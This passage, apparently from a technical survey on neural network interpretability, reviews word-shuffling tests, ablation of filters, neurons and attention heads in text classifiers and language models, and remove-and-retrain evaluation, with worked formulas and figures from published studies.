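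The effect of shuffling also varies greatly by task when the starting network is the same. *SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023) trained the encoder MPNet on several tasks and shuffled the test texts. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points (97.3% to 97.0%) on classifying BBC news articles by topic, 8.3 on IMDb film reviews and 19.8 on TREC questions. Length probably contributes to this, because the news articles average 421 words and contain many more clues to their topic than a ten-word question does to its type.

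A small network trained on MPNet's internal representations of the BBC articles distinguished shuffled articles from intact ones 99.8% of the time, so the representations seem to contain information about order that topic classification doesn't need. This figure may overstate how much they contain, because the shuffling procedure also removed punctuation and capital letters. If the intact articles kept theirs, the network could have used that difference instead of order.

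Even when a sentence's meaning depends on its order, the words may give the order away. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", since rocks don't throw people, but only 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John". They then measured how far a scrambled version $t$ gives away the original sentence $s$:

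$$\mathrm{pmi}(s;t)=\log_2\frac{q(s\mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $q(s\mid t)$ is the probability that the reordering model assigns to the original sentence after seeing the scrambled words, and $p(s)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to it without seeing them. RoBERTa tended to keep its answers more often when this measure was high, though the interval around the overall estimate just includes zero. The measure made a large difference for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, but almost none for SST-2, because the answers there stayed the same even when the order was hard to recover.

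*Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion by studying language itself. Word order usually repeats what the words' meanings already convey, so a model trained on scrambled text could do well overall and still fail on sentences whose meaning depends on word order.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled, then trained it on each task with normal text. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, it was only 3.3 points worse on average than a version pretrained on normal text. On SST-2 it scored 90.41%, compared with 93.75% for the normal version. Either the tasks don't need word order, or the network learns the order it needs while training on them.

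To find out, the researchers shuffled the second stage too and tested on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and on QQP, a task about duplicate questions, but it fell noticeably on the other tasks, including SST-2. Both explanations are therefore partly right. The same problem affects any filter shuffle followed by retraining, because the later layers may learn to compensate for what the shuffle destroyed.

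The shuffled pretraining text also contained more order than it seemed to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa's usual step of splitting rare words into pieces. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in order, and the network could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. In short sentences, some words also ended up beside their old neighbours by chance.

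Leaving even a few neighbouring pairs intact can make scrambled text much easier for a language model to restore. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested this with scrambled expressions. Among expressions the models could explain well in normal order, they restored 18.4% when the scrambling left no neighbouring pair intact and 40.2% when it left two.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, and shuffling the words lowered its accuracy only slightly, because each chatbot has a characteristic vocabulary.

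In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), researchers shuffled the words of language models' written reasoning before asking for the answer. With the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3.1, accuracy on competition mathematics hardly changed, from 78.00% to 77.67%, but accuracy on programming problems fell from 55.91% to 0.25%. A likely reason is that the mathematics answers are single whole numbers, which the model can often find in the shuffled reasoning, whereas a program has to be in the right order. Shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words reduced mathematics accuracy to 16% or less in all three models tested. As with the filters, the size of the blocks being shuffled can matter more than the shuffling itself.

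Current models can still be sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal representations of pairs of language models. Their similarity was 0.47 when both received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase and 0.22 when one received the words scrambled. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but the gap grew through the middle of the network. A classifier built on such a model could have access to plenty of information about word order and still perform almost as well on an easy sentiment task when the words are shuffled.

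Test texts whose labels depend on word order give a clearer result. In PAWS, one of the tasks that Sinha and colleagues used, a model must decide whether two sentences with mostly the same words mean the same thing. A RoBERTa trained without word-position information scored 57.22% on PAWS, about 37 points below the ordinary version's 94.49%. On SST-2, the gap was 10.5 points. For a sentiment classifier, one could use pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good". A network that ignores order must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

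## What happens when filters or units are removed from a trained network?

In the fixed-network tests below, researchers almost always removed a feature by setting its value to zero for every text. In a one-layer text CNN, it is easy to work out what this does. Filter $j$ adds $W_{aj}p_j$ to the total for class $a$, so the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ is

$$L=\sum_j (W_{aj}-W_{bj})\,p_j$$

Removing a filter takes its term out of the sum that determines the predicted label's lead over the other label, and the label changes only if that lead falls below zero. Suppose the network labels a review positive with a lead of 5, and one filter supplies 3 of that. Without the filter, the lead is 2 and the label is still positive, so the filter's contribution doesn't show up as a change in accuracy.

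### Low scores and high scores

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether a text CNN uses the low scores that max-pooling keeps when no run of words matches a filter well. They chose each filter's threshold, mentioned earlier, by a measure called purity. For a threshold $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{purity}(j,t)=\frac{\#\{k:\ p_j(x_k)\ge t\ \text{and}\ \hat y(x_k)=c_j\}}{\#\{k:\ p_j(x_k)\ge t\}}$$

Here $p_j(x_k)$ is filter $j$'s pooled score on text $x_k$, $\hat y(x_k)$ is the network's label for that text, and $c_j$ is the class the filter counts towards. A purity of 0.75 means that the network assigned class $c_j$ to three in four of the texts scoring at least $t$.

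They gave each filter the lowest threshold with a purity of 0.75, set every score below it to zero and ran the network on short film reviews. This zeroed about 44% of the pooled scores, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on electronics reviews were similar. One filter in the film network had 99.99% of its scores zeroed, so the test in effect removed it, again without lowering accuracy.

This was a mild test, though, because low scores add little to any class total, so erasing them changes the totals less than erasing high ones would. The thresholds also tend to preserve the network's original labels. When a filter for praise scores low, the network has often labelled the review negative, and erasing the score then lowers the total for the positive label, which the network had not chosen.

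In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) trained a text CNN on 55,790 short Yelp reviews, ranked its filters by their relevance to each review's correct label, and removed the top few. They compared rankings from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and saliency. LRP divides a class's total among the filters that contributed to it, while saliency measures how fast the total would change if a filter's score changed slightly. If the final layer is linear, LRP gives filter $j$ a relevance of $W_{cj}p_j$ for class $c$ and saliency gives it $W_{cj}$, so only LRP takes account of the filter's score on that review, $p_j$.

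| Filters removed | Accuracy, random filters (%) | Accuracy, highest saliency (%) | Accuracy, highest LRP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| 7 | 99.3 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

These figures start near 100%, although the network's validation accuracy was 95.27%. This is probably because Xiong and colleagues tested only reviews that the network had classified correctly, as they did in another experiment. Removing the seven filters ranked least relevant by LRP left accuracy at 99.45%, about the same as removing seven at random.

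The seven most relevant filters can differ between reviews, so there may be no single set of seven that the network relies on for every review. The drop still shows that the labels of many individual reviews depended on a few filters.

The choice of filters to remove can determine which wrong label the network gives. Xiong and colleagues took 415 customer complaints that a second network had correctly assigned to "bank account or service". When they removed the 15 filters most relevant to that class by LRP, only 7 complaints kept the right label, and 42 moved to "credit card". When they instead chose filters by the difference between their relevance to the two classes, which corresponds to their share of the lead of "bank account or service" over "credit card", no complaint kept the right label and 367 moved to "credit card".

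### Concentrated and spread-out importance

Li and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a network matter most for its predictions in general. They used the relative change in log-likelihood mentioned earlier. Let $E$ be the set of examples and $S(e,c)=-\log P(c\mid e)$ the network's loss on example $e$, whose correct label is $c$. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right. If $S(e,c,\neg d)$ is the loss after setting dimension $d$ to zero, the importance of $d$ is

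$$I(d)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{S(e,c,\neg d)-S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would give useful dimensions negative scores, but its discussion treats positive scores as important.

Dividing by the original loss gives a lot of weight to examples on which the network was already confident. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the example contributes about 9.5 to the average. A fall from 0.50 to 0.25 contributes only 1, even though it is far more likely to change the label, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that many labels changed. No example can contribute less than −1, because the loss can't fall below zero, but there is no upper limit. This helps explain why the word "masterpiece" had an importance of 104 in one of the sentiment networks, while the most harmful word scored −0.90.

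Li and colleagues applied the measure to small networks that labelled words by properties such as part of speech. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units on top of 50-dimensional word vectors. Importance was concentrated in a few input dimensions, and related tasks sometimes shared them. For example, dimension 34 of one set of vectors mattered both for labelling parts of speech and for dividing sentences into phrases. In the higher layers, individual units mattered less and importance was more evenly spread.

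Training with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, also spread importance more evenly among the input dimensions. The network can't depend entirely on a dimension that is often missing. Even with dropout, the two dominant dimensions of the GloVe word vectors stood out when the task was to predict how common a word is. Their values were correlated with word frequency.

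Because of redundancy, a layer can be important even if every unit in it has low importance. Removing many units at once is a better test of the layer's importance. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on classifiers that read the internal values of a translation network. They ranked the network's neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier, then set all but the top or bottom few to zero without retraining the classifier.

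| Neurons kept | Accuracy on English parts of speech (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 |

The ranking clearly separated neurons this classifier used from those it didn't. But even the top tenth performed much worse than the full set, so the classifier also used many neurons with smaller weights.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked the translation network's neurons by how closely their values matched those of a neuron in another, separately trained translation network. Removing the top 50, or 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, compared with 0.5 points for the bottom 50. Removing neurons in order of their importance to a new classifier for parts of speech did less harm to translation, so here too a neuron's usefulness to a new classifier differed from the original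 network's reliance on it.

### Damage that overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so a large loss in one class may hardly affect it. In the clearest example, from image classification, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*). Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

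This helps to explain a surprising earlier result from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). The paper measured each unit's selectivity in an image network, meaning how much more strongly it responded to the class it responded to most than to the others. Selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing the unit harmed the network overall. The correlation was only 0.095 in one network and negative in another. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding for overall accuracy, but also found that removing more selective units caused larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class.

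Removal can also damage one class more than another in text classifiers, even when there are only two classes. Xiong and colleagues also removed the word-vector dimensions most relevant to each Yelp review's correct label. With 150 dimensions removed, the network still labelled 95.65% of negative reviews correctly but only 2.1% of positive ones, because it labelled almost everything negative. On equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its overall accuracy would have been about 49%, which could be mistaken for random guessing rather than a strong bias toward the negative label.

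Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested transformers on classification tasks that included sentiment, emotions and news topics. They used versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 trained for classification, along with the pretrained model Llama-3.2-3B. For each class, they ranked the neurons by the size of their values on texts from that class and removed the top ones. Accuracy fell on that class and on the others. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the top 30% for negative ones, compared with the 30% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. However, a neuron with high values on every text would rank highly for both classes even if it did nothing to distinguish them.

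Haider and colleagues then tried a narrower kind of removal. For each neuron and class, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's values on texts from that class. They intervened only when the value fell in the range

$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma]$$

where $\tau$ sets the width. This reduced the unintended damage to other classes by up to 25 points compared with removing whole neurons, and by up to 14 points in Llama. As in the threshold test on the text CNN, the effect of removal depended on which of a unit's values the researchers erased. A single accuracy drop for the whole unit combines all of them.

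Class sizes also influence how much a removal changes the overall score. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested networks that label the roles of phrases in a sentence, such as who acts and where. In its test data, 55.8% of the examples had the role "theme" and only 5.6% had "location", so a network could lose much of its ability to recognise locations with little effect on the overall score.

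### Why two removals can cost more than their sum

Two redundant filters can each look unnecessary when removed alone. If two filters each add 3 to the earlier review's lead of 5, removing either one leaves a lead of 2, so the label stays the same and the drop is zero. Removing both gives a lead of −1, which changes the label and produces a drop of one error.

The joint drop can also be smaller than the sum of the separate drops. If each of the two filters adds 6 to the lead and other filters reduce it, removing either one changes the label. Removing both still causes only one error on that review, while the separate removals cause two in total.

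The Yelp results show the first pattern. Removing the filter that LRP ranked most relevant lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, assuming that it started at 100%. Removing the next two lowered it by another 7.1 points, the two after that by 12.4, and the last two by 19.1. Removing the later filters did more damage, even though they were less relevant than the first, because the earlier removals had already eliminated much of each review's lead.

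Meyes and colleagues found that removing units together from a small network for recognising handwritten digits could lower accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. They attribute this to redundancy, but it can also happen when two filters respond to entirely different phrases, as long as both phrases occur in the same reviews and support the same label. That label can then keep its lead when either filter is removed but lose it when both are.

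BERT represents each word or word piece as 768 numbers in each of its 12 layers. Each layer ends by normalising these numbers, multiplying each one by a learned scaling factor and adding a learned bias. The scaling factor and bias are unusually large at two positions, 308 and 381. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, trained BERT on several tasks and then set these two weights to zero in all 12 layers, at one or both positions. This changed only 24 weights per position, out of about 110 million in the model. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment and averaged the results over five training runs.

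| Task | Experiment | Drop without 308 | Drop without 381 | Sum | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Kovaleva and colleagues | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Puccetti and colleagues | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| MNLI (how two sentences are related) | Kovaleva and colleagues | 2.2 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |
| MNLI (how two sentences are related) | Puccetti and colleagues | 3.1 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 26.1 |
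| RTE (whether one text implies another) | Kovaleva and colleagues | 7.2 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | Puccetti and colleagues | 4.2 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 11.0 |

On the sentiment task, the drop from removing both positions together was about five times the sum of the separate drops in the first experiment and about two and a half times in the second, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Removing random pairs of other positions made almost no difference. On RTE, the joint drop was smaller than the sum, probably because BERT's accuracy had little room to fall. In the first experiment, it started at only 61.7%, and removing both positions lowered it to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

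Removing these two positions probably damages BERT's general processing of text, which hurts sentiment classification along with other tasks, so the result doesn't show that the positions store sentiment. Puccetti and colleagues found that the values at these positions correlate with how often a word occurred in BERT's pretraining text, much like the dominant dimensions in GloVe vectors. Without the two positions, BERT also loses a common pattern in which its layers draw heavily on punctuation and on the markers at the start and end of a text.

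### One at a time or cumulatively

Testing every pair of units soon becomes impractical, and testing every larger group is impossible. In cumulative removal, researchers instead order the units, remove them one by one without restoring any, and plot accuracy against the number removed.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, compared removing single attention heads from BERT with removing all but one head in a layer. An attention head lets the network draw on other words in the text when it processes each word, and BERT has 12 in each of its 12 layers. In a version trained on MNLI, removing any one head usually made little difference. When they reduced one layer at a time to the head that did best on separate data, accuracy fell by only 0.96 points even in the worst-affected layer.

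A BERT with a single head in every layer would lose far more than the roughly 3.5 points those losses add up to, because 92% of its heads would be gone. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole network, beginning with the least important, accuracy stayed about the same until 40% were gone and then fell sharply. On SST-2, they could remove up to 60% before the loss became noticeable. The network could therefore do without most heads individually but still needed a large share of them.

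The order in which heads are removed affects the curve. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each head's output. This worked better than ranking them by the accuracy drop from removing each one alone. A head's importance changes as others are removed, so the accuracy drop from removing one head is an imperfect guide to which heads can safely be removed together.

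Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also preferred cumulative removal for image networks, because these are often highly redundant. They found that ranking neurons from all layers in a single list creates another problem. In networks with ReLU, neurons that carried more information about the class were more important than others in the same layer, but this relationship disappeared or reversed across the whole network. Informative neurons are more common in the deeper layers, so a neuron's rank in the whole network partly reflects which layer it is in.

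Cumulative removal also shows the limits of dropout. Morcos and colleagues trained image networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, and all of them withstood the removal of about the same share of units as was dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on the true labels held up much better. A network can survive dropout by keeping just enough copies of the same information, so a small drop in accuracy after a few removals doesn't guarantee a small drop after more.

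### Neurons in recent language models

A few neurons can be critical even in modern language models, which have far more neurons than BERT. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, then removed neurons cumulatively, starting with those that changed most. Removing three neurons destroyed several models' ability to produce language.

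Qin and colleagues measured the probability that a 70-billion-parameter model would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It was 0.738 after they removed one neuron, 0.457 after two and 0.000005 after three. "Paris" was still the most likely answer after two removals, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have shown no damage until the third. The probability itself also collapsed at that point, so the collapse isn't just a result of counting labels. These figures don't show what removing the third neuron alone would do, but Qin and colleagues report that only removing the group together triggers the collapse.

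A sentiment classifier built on such a model would presumably fail too, even if none of the three neurons was related to sentiment. More specific tests measure a particular kind of change and compare it with the effect of random removals. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 grammar-related neurons, about 1.1% of those examined in a 32-layer model. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. This is good evidence that the neurons affect grammatical choices, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a sentence can often continue correctly with more than one part of speech.

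Further training can also change how much a model's performance drops when neurons are removed. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) tested models on medical tasks after removing their most active neurons. Models with further training lost a smaller share of their original score than the base models did, and Llama-3 lost a larger share than Qwen2.5. Because the study divides each drop by the original score, a fall from 80% to 60% counts the same as one from 40% to 30%. Its percentages therefore can't be compared directly with drops in points.

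In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) identified candidate neurons for ablation in a classifier that detects emotions in several languages, built on XLM-R, but left the ablation itself to future work. A few neurons varied sharply for sadness, while the variation for joy was spread over many. This suggests that removing a few neurons would harm sadness detection more than joy detection. A test of this would need to report accuracy for each emotion, since a loss confined to sadness could be hard to see in the overall figure.

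## If the rest of the network is retrained, what does the test still show?

Retraining can repair the damage caused by removing a feature. In the earlier example, two filters, A and B, respond to the same phrases of praise. Suppose instead that the final layer gives all the weight to A. Removing A from the fixed network lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%. If the experimenter then retrains the final layer, it learns to use B and accuracy returns to 90%. The test with retraining therefore shows no drop, even though the original network depended completely on A.

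In the earlier notation, where $A_g(S)$ is the accuracy of network $g$ with only the features in $S$ intact, the fixed-network drop $\Delta_j$ and the retrained drop $R_j$ for an original network $f$ are

$$\Delta_j=A_f(D)-A_f(D\setminus\{j\}),\qquad R_j=A_f(D)-\max_g A_g(D\setminus\{j\})$$

The last term is the accuracy of the best network trainable without feature $j$. The original network with feature $j$ disabled is one candidate for $g$. The best candidate is at least as accurate, so $R_j\le\Delta_j$.

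A large retrained drop is therefore good evidence of reliance. If no network can do well without the feature, the original didn't do well without it either. A small retrained drop is compatible with any amount of reliance, from none to total. (Training doesn't always find the best network, so the measured $R_j$ can be too high.)

### The sentiment neuron

In the best-known example on text, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), not to detect sentiment. The model was a type of LSTM with 4,096 units, whose values it updated after every byte. To classify reviews, they ran the model to the end of each one and trained a logistic regression on the final values. The regression multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds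 up the results and chooses a label by whether the total is above or below zero.

On IMDb film reviews, the final values of one unit fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit contained "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis".

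If adding the other 4,095 units gains little, they may contain nothing about sentiment, or they may repeat the information in the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, separated these possibilities by deleting the neuron. They left the released language model unchanged and trained new logistic regressions on all its units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the neuron alone. SST and MR contain sentences from film reviews, CR contains customer reviews of products, and IMDb contains full-length film reviews.

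| Units available to the new classifier | SST (%) | MR (%) | CR (%) | IMDb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose, which Donnelly and Roegiest read as a sign that the neuron hinders classification, but the rise amounts to only about two more sentences classified correctly. Using the neuron alone lowered accuracy more, at least on the shorter texts. On SST, it raised the error rate from 8.24% to 11.48%, an increase of 39%. The neuron comes closest to matching the full set of neurons on IMDb, the source of the original claim.

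Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the results. The neuron's presence in some of the sets can't explain this, because a random set of 100 would include it only about once in 41 draws. Some other single neurons also came close to the sentiment neuron's accuracy.

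In another experiment, they removed units cumulatively, from the highest weight in the full classifier to the lowest, and accuracy still matched the sentiment neuron's when about 100 units remained. This result is harder to interpret because they don't explain whether "highest" refers to a weight's size or its signed value, or whether they retrained the classifier at each step. If they sorted by signed value, the last hundred units would be the ones that count most towards one of the labels, so their good performance would be less surprising.

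Together, the experiments refute the claim that nearly all the sentiment information is in one neuron. The neuron is still an unusually compact summary of sentiment, since matching it took about a hundred ordinary units.

How much the original classifier relied on the neuron is a separate question. The neuron's weight stood out from the rest, and the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues used in training may have encouraged this. An L1 penalty increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose the neuron has the value 1 on positive reviews and each of ten other units has the value 0.1. Raising the classifier's score by 2 takes a weight of 2 on the neuron, or weights summing to 20 on the other units. The penalty therefore favours the neuron when it is available, but a classifier retrained without it can still use the other units.

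A test of the original classifier's reliance on the neuron would keep the classifier's weights and replace only the neuron's value, for example with its value on another review. The resulting drop in IMDb accuracy could be anywhere from about half a point to more than 40 points. The results from deleting the neuron can't narrow that range, because they come from classifiers trained without it.

There is better evidence that the language model itself used the neuron. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value at 1, the model generated favourable reviews, and at −1 it generated mostly unfavourable ones. Some of the negative samples included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence consists of sample reviews rather than an accuracy figure, but it comes from the original network with its weights unchanged.

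### When a second dimension takes over

The same gap between the two tests appears in the word-labelling networks of Li and colleagues. After retraining, the networks relied on dimension 26 of the GloVe word vectors instead of dimension 31, so their retrained accuracy shows almost nothing about how heavily the original networks relied on dimension 31.

| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
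|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (accuracy) | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
| Names of people, places and so on (accuracy) | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| Sentiment of single words (accuracy) | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Word frequency (error, lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

The fall to 0.818 on sentiment is probably due to chance. The test set had only 446 words, so the fall amounts to about 17 words, and accuracy recovered when the networks had even less information.

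The exception is word frequency, which is correlated with the values of the two dimensions. Removing them raised the error in predicting frequency by 18%. The remaining 48 dimensions apparently contained enough information to label parts of speech, but not enough to fully replace what was lost about frequency. Li and colleagues conclude that the original networks used the two dimensions because frequency is a helpful clue, while the retrained ones could use redundant information elsewhere.

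### Important words or common words?

Marzban and Crick, who had shuffled the filters of a text CNN and retrained the layers above, also used retraining to test which words matter. They ranked the words in their film reviews by an importance score calculated from the first layer:

$$\mathrm{importance}(\mathbf{w})=\sum_{f}\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\left|w_i\,F_{fsi}\right|$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th number in the word's vector, and $F_{fsi}$ is the weight that multiplies it in slot $s$ of filter $f$. They then trained new networks, including their word vectors, from scratch on reviews containing only some of the words.

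| Words kept | Number of words | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,363 | 85.33 |
| Most important 5% | 1,169 | 84.42 |
| All except the most important 5% | 22,194 | 74.52 |
| Random 5% | 1,169 | 64.29 |

The top 5% of words (1,169 words) were almost enough on their own. Without them, the best accuracy a new network reached was 10.81 points lower, so a network trained on all the words probably relies heavily on them as a group. In a related series of runs, accuracy was 78.16% with 234 words and 74.62% with 117.

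The formula's contribution is less clear. It adds up the absolute values of the products, whereas in a real slot score positive and negative products can cancel. A slot with weights (3, −3) gives a word with vector (1, 1) a score of 0, but the formula gives the same word an importance of 6. The formula also ignores the later layers, which determine whether a filter's score affects the label. Doubling a word's vector doubles its importance, so the ranking partly measures vector length.

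Vector length may in turn depend on how common a word is. Word2Vec starts with small random vectors and adjusts them as the words appear in the text, so the vectors of rare words may stay short. If so, the top 5% would contain many common words, while a random 5% would contain mostly rare ones, since most words in a large vocabulary are rare.

This could explain much of the 20-point gap between the two. Suppose the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/r$, and the 150 most common words are stop words that have already been deleted. The next 1,169 words would make up about 43% of the remaining text, compared with an average of 5% for a random selection of the same size. A 120-word review would keep about 52 words with the common set and 6 with a random one, and almost any classifier would do better with 52.

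*Deep NLP Explainer* (Marzban and Crick, 2021) provides some support for this explanation. It compares the formula with a second ranking, based on how much a model's prediction changes, on average, when it processes each word. The formula's top words occurred in more of the reviews, but networks trained on either selection did about equally well on IMDb, so frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A direct check, which neither paper reports, would be to retrain on the 1,169 most common words, and again on random words matched for frequency with the important ones.

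### The case for retraining

The main argument for retraining is that a fixed network may fail on altered inputs simply because it has never seen anything like them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with an average colour. The accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the labels was still there.

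ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tests methods that rank the parts of an input by importance. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and compares their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop more than it does after random removal.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They calculated the $i$-th feature as

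$$x_i=0.1\,a_i z+d_i\,\eta+0.1\,\epsilon$$

The label is 1 if the number $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The terms $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random noise, and $a_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed weights, with $a_i$ nonzero only for the four informative features. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, the performance of a fixed linear model fell quickly, but retrained models did not get worse until the researchers began removing the informative features. They consider this a flaw in the fixed-network test, because the test makes a useless ranking of the features look good.

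The equation suggests another interpretation. The noise $\eta$ reaches all 16 features and is typically about ten times as large as the signal. A feature that contains only noise is useful for subtracting that noise from the others, so the fixed model probably did rely on the "uninformative" features. A retrained model can subtract the noise using only the four informative features. If so, the fixed-network test correctly showed which features the model used, while the retrained test correctly showed which features contained information about the label.

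Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining evaluates a different model from the one whose features they ranked. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still very likely to mean that the removed inputs were informative to the original model, which agrees with the inequality above. If accuracy doesn't drop, they accept that redundancy may be the reason.

### Redundant words and leaked labels

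Text is often redundant. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a network uses only "great", a correct importance ranking puts "great" first and "liked" much lower. But a network retrained with "great" masked can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct ranking looks wrong.

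Recursive ROAR accounts for redundant words by recalculating the ranking after each round. It masks the top 10% of words, retrains the network, ranks the remaining words using the new network, masks another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, "liked" moves up the ranking, and the next round removes it. On a set of medical records with many redundancies, only the recursive version showed that one common ranking method was better than chance.

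Madsen and colleagues tested four ranking methods on eight datasets with an LSTM and RoBERTa. They scored each method by how far accuracy fell below the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. No method was consistently best. On SNLI, a dataset for classifying how two sentences are related, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with the LSTM, worse than random masking, and 56.7% with RoBERTa.

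Retraining can also introduce a new clue. If a ranking method marks "bad" as important evidence for the negative label, the experimenter masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. A retrained network can then learn that an unmasked "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues found cases in which accuracy rose as they masked more words, and they attribute this to this kind of leak, which makes a ranking look worse than it is.

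They also concede that their recursive test evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by training the model on texts with masked words from the start. Masked texts are then familiar to the model, so the experimenter can apply the test without retraining it. However, the result applies to a model trained with masking, which may have learned to spread its reliance over more words than an ordinary model.

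### What a retrained score follows

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, object that a better ROAR score doesn't have to mean a more accurate account of the model. They prove this with an example in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are random bits and the label equals $X_1$. $X_1$ is the important feature for half the models, and $X_2$ is for the other half. An accurate ranking puts each model's important feature first, so for half the models it removes $X_2$, and the label can still be read from $X_1$. A ranking that always puts $X_1$ first removes the label's information every time. It scores better, even though it is the same for every model and so reveals nothing about any of them.

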